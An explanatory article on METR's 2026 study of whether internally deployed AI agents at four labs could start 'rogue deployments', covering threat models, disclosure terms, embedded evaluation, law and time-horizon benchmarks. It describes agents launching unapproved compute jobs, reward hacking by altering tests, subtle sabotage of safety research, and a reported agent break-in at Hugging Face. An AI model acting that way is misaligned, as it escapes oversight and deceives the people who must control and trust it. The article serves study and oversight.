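# METR's 2026 study of rogue AI deployments inside AI companies

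## What METR set out to judge, and what it concluded

On 19 May 2026, the American research nonprofit METR published the Frontier Risk Report, a study of AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using for their own work in February and March of that year. METR wanted to know whether those systems could start running on their own, without any human knowing or agreeing, and whether they could keep going once the company tried to find and stop them. It concluded that the systems could plausibly start small operations of this kind but not robust ones. It expected the robustness of such operations to rise substantially within months.

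METR (pronounced "meter") stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. On its website, METR describes its purpose as studying the leading AI agents to find out whether the companies that build them are heading towards a loss of control. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the group in 2022. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation work and announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, according to a profile in Business Standard, which puts its staff at around 35. METR is best known for measuring how long a task an AI system can finish unaided. That length doubled about every seven months over six years. Donations fund nearly all of METR's work. It takes no money from AI companies but makes heavy use of free access to their models. In October 2026, after the study, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal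 tools much like that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

METR studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a computer, code and the internet. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), a chatbot answers and then waits for the next message, whereas an agent can work for a long time without human supervision. For example, an engineer might ask an agent why a piece of software keeps crashing. The agent reads the error logs, changes some code, runs a test, checks the result and tries again, perhaps for hours, and the engineer may read only the summary at the end. To do this, the agent needs permission to open files, run programs and start machines. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*,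 an advocacy newsletter's account of the study, agents inside the four companies often had permissions comparable to those of human employees.

### Why companies use their strongest models before anyone else

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, for its own work. By the time the public can use a leading model, the developer's staff have usually had it for weeks or months. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, mention that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it only on 7 April. Both the start of that internal use and several weeks of it fall inside the period METR assessed.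 (METR does not disclose whether it tested this particular model, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) points out.)

Companies delay releasing a model partly because they want to test it before selling it. But unreleased models are also useful, especially for building the next model. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. In a later study of Anthropic alone, METR estimated from benchmark scores that the company had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The models behind that acceleration were unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Delaney and colleagues also expect some reluctance among companies to sell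 a model that speeds up AI research, because competitors would get the same help.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internally deployed models by the jobs they do, because those jobs put a model close to the training systems, safety tests and code that a developer most needs to protect. A model counts if it does AI research, produces training data, evaluates other models or maintains core infrastructure, even when customers can use the same model. This seems a better guide to the danger than whether the model is on sale, since an agent that can edit the training code has the same access either way.

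Internal deployment also affects people outside the company. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as "upstream" of public release, because what a company does with its models in private determines which products exist later, and how soon. Yet outside scrutiny mostly begins at release. METR objected to this well before the study, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which compares the approach to crash tests for cars. Crash tests suit a product whose main danger is to its buyer, but a model with access to its developer's own systems could do damage before it has any buyers. California and New York have passed statutes that require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but as Delaney and colleagues observe, neither statute sets a minimum standard for the plan.

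### The study and its conclusion

METR ran the study as a pilot, with an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an entity-based assessment, meaning that METR examined each company as a whole and designed the exercise for periodic repetition, with another round tentatively planned for late 2026. The older habit was to examine one model at the moment of its release. 80,000 Hours gives a good reason for the change: tests of a model can show what it is able and inclined to do, but whether it could get away with anything depends on the company's technical set-up, which a test of the model alone cannot show. METR regards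 the result as the first cross-industry assessment of misalignment risks from internally deployed agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. (Misalignment is the field's word for a model pursuing something other than what its developers intended.)

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents can take, motive is whether they might attempt those actions, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. The kind of harm METR had in mind requires all three.

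METR's main finding was that internal agents at the time "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments". It defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". It calls a small one a minimal rogue deployment, meaning one not built to withstand an investigation or a serious attempt to shut it down. As 80,000 Hours describes it, an agent would take roughly as much computing power as the employee it works for could reach, use it to set up machines that run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight.

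According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. This conclusion rests on the agents' lack of ability, and Delaney and colleagues warn that safety arguments of this kind are the most likely to erode as models improve.

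In its executive summary, METR said without conditions that it expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments "to increase substantially in the coming months". Futurism quotes a fuller passage in which METR expects the increase "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring". A company that tightened its monitoring and stayed safe would not contradict the conditional forecast.

Some accounts also dropped the word "plausibly". 80,000 Hours told its audience that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity at all four companies, and that they could use a small rogue deployment to pursue goals of their own. METR's summary qualifies the first claim with "plausibly" and does not mention independent goals. Secure AI Now was more careful, although it was campaigning for legislation. It told its readers that METR had not concluded that the agents held coherent long-term goals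 and did not think they could directly take over.

### Where the idea of a rogue deployment comes from

Buck Shlegeris introduced the term "rogue deployment" in 2024, in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He defined it as a deployment of a model "where the safety measures are absent". He used "safety measures" to mean whatever a company applies to every use of the model, including use by its own staff, to prevent harm. One example is a monitor, an automated system (usually another model) that reads agents' actions and reasoning and flags misbehaviour. Another is any security measure that makes it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run a copy of it.

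Shlegeris distinguished rogue deployments by where the model runs. In an external deployment, the weights have left the company and the model runs on hardware the company does not control. In an internal one, the model runs in the company's own data centre but outside the safeguards. The model itself, an employee, or a hacker who has broken in but cannot get the weights out could be responsible. Shlegeris suspected that internal deployments might be the bigger problem. A company can cap the data that leaves its data centre, which gives it a fair chance of noticing theft, but an internal deployment need not send the weights anywhere. However, the company knows where its data centre is and can, at great expense, shut the whole centre down.

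Shlegeris singled out the start of a rogue deployment because he thought it would be much easier for an AI to achieve than a catastrophe, by which he meant an unacceptable end result such as an AI amassing great power or starting a war. A catastrophe takes either a few wildly superhuman actions or a very large number of lesser ones. He did not expect the first dangerous models to be wildly superhuman, so they would need the large number, and each additional action would give the safeguards another chance to catch them. He estimated that a model with direct access to its own weights could start a rogue deployment with about twenty lines of simple code. It could then take its many actions with much less to constrain it. He thought that even ten processors for one hour might be enough, since a model could use them to take thousands of steps in search of a more lasting foothold.

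The claim that a rogue deployment is easy to start depends on what access agents have, as Shlegeris acknowledged. By 2026 some developers had closed off the simplest way to start one. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require a second person to approve access to the model weights, which makes it harder for an agent to run a copy of the newest model. This does less to prevent a minimal rogue deployment, because agents often share employees' ordinary tools, which include ways of starting computing jobs.

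METR's definition of a rogue deployment is narrower than Shlegeris's in one respect and can be broader in another. Shlegeris counted any use of a model without safeguards, whoever was behind it, while METR counts only agents running by themselves, which excludes use by thieves and disloyal employees. METR also changed the criterion from the absence of safeguards to the absence of human knowledge or permission. If a company's monitor were still reading everything done by agents that nobody had approved or noticed, METR would call those agents rogue, but Shlegeris would not because the safety measures would be in place. METR's finding about small rogue deployments is therefore somewhat less alarming than it would be under Shlegeris's definition, since such deployments might still be monitored.

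The phrase "without human knowledge or permission" is best read as covering any deployment that lacks permission, even after humans discover it. If the phrase also required that humans not know, a deployment would stop being rogue as soon as somebody noticed it, and it would make no sense to ask, as METR does, whether a rogue deployment could survive the company's efforts to shut it down.

### Four invented cases

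An engineer might ask an agent to make a program run faster. The agent finds this hard and instead alters the timing test, so that the program only appears faster. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task. The agent has disobeyed and deceived the engineer, but it is not a rogue deployment under either definition, because the engineer started it, knows it is running and can stop it, and the usual safeguards apply. Such behaviour is still relevant to the study as evidence about motive, because an agent that will cheat to finish a task might also break other rules to finish it.

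Now suppose that the agent is running out of its allotted computing power. Without asking, it uses the engineer's account to start a job on other machines, where more agents continue the work. METR counts this as a minimal rogue deployment. Shlegeris's verdict would depend on whether the company's safeguards extend to the new machines. The agent may have an ordinary reason for doing this, without hating its makers or wanting to escape. 80,000 Hours considers extra computing power the main reason a model might have had for a rogue deployment in mid-2026, because it makes the agent more likely to finish its task and win approval.

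Small changes to this case would change the answer. If the new job only sorts data and runs no agents, the agent has taken resources without permission but has not started a deployment. If the engineer had told it to "use whatever machines you need", it would have had at least loose permission. Companies that let agents inherit an employee's permissions will often face this second difficulty. They will need rules about what an agent may start on its own, or it will be unclear when an agent has acted without permission.

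In the third case, an employee who is impatient with the monitoring switches it off and runs an unreleased model for a private project. This is a rogue deployment by Shlegeris's definition because the safety measures are absent, and he expressly included employees who skip safety steps out of laziness. It is not one by METR's definition because a human knows about it and is directing it, even though the company has not given permission. The distinction matters in practice because METR could study the agents to judge whether they would misbehave, whereas judging employees calls for vetting and personnel records. However, an agent in the employee's unmonitored session has a better opportunity to start a rogue deployment of its own than it would have had otherwise.

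In the last case, a safety team asks an agent to run experiments on whether a new model is trustworthy. The agent works only on approved machines, and a monitor reads every step. But the agent chooses test questions that slightly favour the new model, gives an awkward result less prominence than it deserves, and recommends a line of enquiry that it has reason to think will lead nowhere. The team concludes that the new model is safe. METR would not count this as a rogue deployment, because humans knew about the agent and approved of its task, and Shlegeris would not either, because every safeguard was in place.

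### What the study left out

Shlegeris thought such an agent could still do harm. He listed the sabotage of safety research among the catastrophes that could happen without any rogue deployment, while all the safeguards were running and failed to detect it. He also wanted developers to make two arguments for the safety of their models: that no rogue deployment will begin while the safeguards are in place, and that the model will not directly cause a catastrophe under those safeguards. METR's verdict bears on the first. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary of the study, METR did not cover the indirect undermining of human control. That exclusion applies to the agent that skews its experiments.

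This is a large omission. Transformer reports that subtle sabotage of research tends to worry people in the industry more than any other threat from internal models, because small distortions are hard to catch when nobody knows in advance what the right result of an experiment is. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the training data of its successors. The effects could build up over generations of models. Shlegeris was also least sure of his own reasoning on this point. The most compelling exception he had heard to the rule that catastrophes take many actions was that a model might spoil the alignment of its successors in only a few, for instance by tampering with their training data. If that is right, the safeguards would have few chances to work, and the agent would not need a rogue deployment.

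METR's choice is still defensible for a first attempt. A rogue deployment uses machines, leaves records and appears on somebody's bill, so it makes sense to ask whether a company would find it and could turn it off. Investigators have no comparable test for a slightly biased experiment, because they would have to know what an honest researcher would have done differently.

METR's conclusion covers only agents that misbehave on their own initiative at the four developers that took part. It does not cover the public's misuse of released models, or employees who misuse or steal a model, though Delaney and colleagues give those employees as much attention as they give the agents.

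## Getting access to unreleased models and company information

The models were unreleased and the four companies kept most details of their safeguards private, so METR depended on what the companies agreed to share. According to METR's executive summary, they gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers, and "raw" means that METR saw this reasoning itself rather than the tidied summary that customers often get. Raw reasoning matters most for judging motive, because it may show that an agent that seemed to break a rule by mistake knew the rule and decided to ignore it. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which a model trying to evade a monitor nearly always stated its plan prominently in its reasoning.

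The companies gave METR non-public information about their models' abilities, the pace of progress, and how they used and monitored AI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) specifically mentions descriptions of the companies' monitoring set-ups and cases in which the companies had seen a model's written reasoning mislead. METR could test a model's abilities itself, but for monitoring it had to rely much more on the companies' descriptions.

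METR could partly check those descriptions at Anthropic. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside the company trying to defeat some of its monitoring. An Anthropic employee had suggested this exercise separately from the study, but METR used the findings and said it would like similar collaborations with other companies. The exercise made Anthropic's weaknesses more likely to be found, so a shorter list of known flaws at Google, Meta or OpenAI would not be evidence of better monitoring.

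METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. METR based the public report on the approved facts, its own tests and published material. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, to notify them rather than to ask for approval, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

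The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement because it had to submit some earlier reports for approval. But the companies could still keep specific facts out of it. For example, if METR had learned that one company's monitor read only a tenth of what its agents did, the company could have kept that figure out of the report, though it could not have stopped METR from writing that monitoring had large gaps. Readers would then have had to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the figure behind it.

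### Assessing a company instead of a model

METR had been planning an entity-based assessment since at least autumn 2025. Its progress report from that period describes a plan to periodically assess the risk that each company loses control of its AI, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The idea grew out of METR's pre-release review of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR has kept doing pre-release reviews, and its list of posts, *Updates*, includes those of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

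A review tied to a release misses any model that the company never releases. One such model was involved in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Release reviews also tend to happen weeks after internal use begins and to leave out the company's own safeguards.

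An entity-based assessment has a different gap, because it can miss models that arrive between rounds. METR's window closed on 16 March, and a company could have been using a stronger model by the time the public report came out nine weeks later. If Claude Mythos Preview had reached Anthropic's staff three weeks later, it would have fallen outside the window. A team that covers four companies also has less time for each model than a team that studies a single model, and may miss a fault peculiar to one of them. Finally, a release review can lead a company to postpone a launch, whereas METR's study described models that were already in use.

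The two methods complement each other. Requiring a new assessment whenever a company starts using a much stronger model widely in-house would cover much of what both methods miss.

### What METR conceded to the companies

In a footnote to its executive summary, METR warned that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability" and listed what it had conceded. The largest concession was that a company could leave without METR telling anyone, until it approved its first non-public fact for publication. The company with the most embarrassing facts has the most reason to leave, so this option could make the industry look safer than it is, especially in the evidence on opportunity, where a poorly monitored company has the most to hide. METR names the four companies that took part, but readers cannot tell from this whether a fifth began and left. The option also gave the four some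 leverage, since METR could have lost everything else a company had to offer in a dispute over one fact. But the study had no precedent, and some companies might not have joined without this option.

Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that companies removed interesting details that supported its key claims. METR had seen those details, so their removal did not change its own view, but it left readers with less evidence than METR had for both alarming and reassuring claims. Readers also cannot tell whether an anonymised weakness exists at the company with the strongest model or the one with the weakest.

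METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. A careful author would cut many such claims anyway, but METR mentions no similar rule for equally weak flattering claims, and cutting only the unflattering ones makes the companies look better. This affects the evidence on motive most, because it consists partly of incidents and impressions, and several weak signs that point the same way can justify more concern than any one of them alone. Much of the evidence on means comes from test scores, which are harder to soften.

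Lastly, METR tried not to invite salient comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. This makes the four look more alike than they may be, so the least careful company appears better than it should and the most careful gets no credit. The worst case matters more than the average here, because one badly guarded company is enough for a rogue deployment. Rankings would also have given the companies a reason to compete on safety, though the company that expected to come last would probably have declined to take part.

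METR explains these choices by its need for strong working relationships with the companies. The same need affected smaller decisions. For example, METR set what it calls a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. One reader commented beneath METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. In the footnote itself, METR responds to such worries by saying that it still stands by its claims and conclusions. It considers the pilot an excellent step towards a model that others can repeat, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

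This defence is stronger for one half of the verdict than for the other. Most of the concessions would make companies look safer than they are, so they hardly weaken the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible. The finding that the agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust is more vulnerable to them. METR attributes that finding to the agents' lack of ability, which it could test directly, rather than to the companies' accounts of their own safeguards. This protects the finding unless a company held back its strongest model.

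### From supplied information to embedded assessment

An assessor who asks a company for information learns only what the company thinks to mention or agrees to look up. Embedded assessment, in which outside researchers work inside the company with access to its systems and staff, is meant to reduce that dependence. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues for it by listing four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence: (1) training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, (2) strong tests find no tendency to do so, (3) the model never tried it during internal deployment, and (4) somebody would notice if the model ever reasoned about subversion. An outsider with access only to the model can investigate the second claim, but checking the first requires training records, and checking the third requires records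 of what agents did for the company's own staff.

METR briefly got this kind of access after the Hugging Face break-in. It reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who had led the risk study, worked on site at the company with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total.

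The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The answer could shift some of the blame onto the test. The agreement excluded several large questions: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked and how far the security breach had gone. It also confined the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and kept compromising its infrastructure after 13 July.

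OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts with raw chains of thought, computing credits that METR values at roughly $400,000, and conversations with nine researchers. It did not let them run the main model involved, which it said it had also closed to its own researchers. The three investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out deception in that analysis. OpenAI had agreed in advance that METR could publicly describe the scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version.

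Critics thought the team was too small and the scope far too narrow. Some refused to call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact what it disliked and would decide whether to let the same people in next time. METR came close to conceding the point about independence, writing that it had been conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. The complaint about scope is more serious. Readers can allow for cautious wording, but they can't know what an investigation of the excluded questions would have found. The excluded questions about safeguards and wider patterns are also among those that a study of rogue deployments most needs to answer.

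An overlapping review of OpenAI's monitoring, from 21 July to 11 August, had even stricter publication terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

In mid-October METR proposed that developers instead allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. The openness requirement would replace one of the weakest parts of the spring pilot, in which METR used its own discretion about when to mention a redaction. Under the proposal, readers would always learn that a company had removed something.

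#### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and urged competitors to do the same. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

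Anthropic's staff may talk to the six METR researchers as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, but customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, although it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted contents, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A Reuters story carried by NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

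METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. It will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory they have other significant business with.

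Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejected that comparison in September, before the detailed terms came out, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR announced funding commitments of around $71 million in August, so it has money to grow, and the absence of a veto answers some of the worry about control. But the objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic could end METR's access, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

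The right to publish is also worth less if the evidence stays secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to protect information that could help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. (This assessment began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, as an Anthropic co-founder told readers in a post that Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes.)

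Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked under older terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Those terms let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. The later review probably differed because it drew on about eleven weeks of internal data about how fast Anthropic's research was moving, while the earlier one drew only on a risk report that Anthropic had written. Deeper access uncovers more that a company will want to keep from competitors, so better access may make it harder to publish a review in full.

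#### OpenAI's agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has the broadest task. Six of its people will spend four months examining the four claims it set out in October, and it will publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the survey of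 misalignment METR proposed. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors still awaits agreement on scope.

These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. An approved list makes this less likely because it favours people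 the company already expects to be relevant.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. More importantly, as thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had put that task first when he described what embedded evaluators were for.

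### What the law requires

Every arrangement described so far was voluntary. In September the leading laboratories signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they can still choose the assessors and negotiate the terms. American laws on internal use come from the states and mainly require companies to produce documentation.

California's SB 53 was the only one of three relevant state laws in force when Transformer surveyed them in July 2026. The law requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to review whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company. The largest developers must also report on these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, where one adviser reads the reports.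 An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but the companies opposed this and legislators dropped it, so outsiders cannot tell what they contain.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same wording on internal use and takes effect in 2027. It lets the state's financial regulator issue detailed rules, which could in principle specify what a company must report. Illinois's SB 315 will require third-party audits from January 2028, but the auditors will only check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good. None of the three laws gives outside assessors access close to what METR had in its pilot. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks the laws may not even have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general cited that break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss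 of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The European Union has stronger formal powers. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define "appropriate". Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The extent to which these powers cover companies' internal use of models is disputed. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped.

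A federal law could also weaken the state laws. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden significant parts of them in exchange for federal rules, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### Whether to make assessments compulsory

Secure AI Now concluded from METR's study that Congress should require third-party evaluation. METR itself made a milder recommendation, that the whole industry adopt periodic assessment of internal use. The best argument for a legal requirement is that METR had to make concessions to keep companies in the pilot. It let them leave silently and avoided comparing them. A legal duty to take part would make those concessions unnecessary. It would also bring in developers that never volunteered and let assessors ask about safeguards or earlier incidents without first negotiating for permission. Legal requirements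 could also speed up disclosure. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that an unreleased model had posted test results on the internet against instructions, and no law had required it to do so.

In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against settled rules, but AI companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A company's model may do well on an alignment test merely because its training taught it to do well on such tests. If a law required a verdict under these conditions, assessors would have to rely on private judgement or assess something easy to check, such as companies' compliance with their own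 plans, as Illinois has done.

Forcing companies to give access might also make them less forthcoming. METR thanked staff at all four companies for putting substantial effort into a process with no template, but a company that expects penalties may have its lawyers answer the questions instead. Each assessor with deep access also adds a security risk, because secrets can leak from it. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

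Cotra's objection is strongest against a law that sets a pass mark, and much weaker against one that requires companies to admit a qualified assessor, answer questions about internal use and let the assessor publish a list of what it could not see or print. Companies could comply with the second kind of law without a settled science of alignment, and the published evidence would help researchers develop one. Lawmakers would still have to decide who counts as qualified and how to protect trade secrets, two difficult questions on which the companies under assessment currently have the largest say.

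## Measuring what the agents could do

METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), four of which it had built, and eight open-ended challenge tasks. It also considered what the companies told it about their use of agents, public information about how AI performs in real work, and what it calls "noteworthy absences of evidence".

The benchmarks allow numerical comparisons between models, but their tasks are tidier than most real work. The eight challenge tasks were more open-ended. In one, agents tried to hack METR's infrastructure, and in another they had to work out how to mimic sunlight. Eight tasks are too few to show a trend, but a bad failure on one can reveal a weakness that the benchmarks miss. METR also learned from the companies that agents were doing significant engineering work. A rogue deployment would start on the same systems,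 so an agent that already builds and repairs them has shown much of the technical skill it would need to start one.

If agents could have reliably run a profitable business by themselves in early 2026, somebody would probably have got rich that way, so the lack of a known case is a reason to doubt that they could. This argument is weaker for unreleased models, because few people have used them and those people have reasons to keep quiet about the results.

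### How a time horizon works

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself may need far less time or far more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, ranging from one-step questions that take a second or so to programming projects of up to 30 hours.

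They began by timing people. Professionals with about five years' relevant experience attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length was the average time of those who succeeded. (The average was a geometric mean, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating.) AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored each try as a success or a failure. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each agent's results:

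p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β × (log h − log t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, x is zero and p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes x by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

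Suppose an agent tries 20 tasks at each of five lengths, with these invented results:

| Time a skilled person needs | Successes out of 20 | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 17 | 85% |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 76% |
| 1 hour | 13 | 64% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 36% |
| 8 hours | 5 | 24% |

The best-fitting curve has an h of two hours and a β of 0.57, using base-2 logarithms. So the agent's time horizon is two hours, even though none of its tasks takes exactly two hours. For the last row, log 2 is 1 and log 8 is 3, so x is 0.57 × (1 − 3), or −1.14, which gives a p of 0.24.

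The 50% threshold is a convention, and changing it changes the time horizon a great deal. The invented agent's 80% horizon is only 22 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio among real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Neither figure quite suits a study of rogue deployments. A company may run thousands of agents, so a 5% chance of success could be enough for one of them to start a rogue deployment. On the invented curve, agents succeed 5% of the time at tasks of about 72 hours. Staying hidden requires much greater reliability, because a single failure could expose the whole operation, and the curve reaches 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. These numbers lie well outside the invented data and show only how much the required reliability matters. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

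The human completion times behind the measure are uncertain too. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR's public page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers only public models, so the nearest published figure for the study's window is about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If the same ratio held, an employee who knew the code well might finish a 12-hour task in between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

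Outsiders who have redone the calculation trust the trend more than the individual time horizons. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

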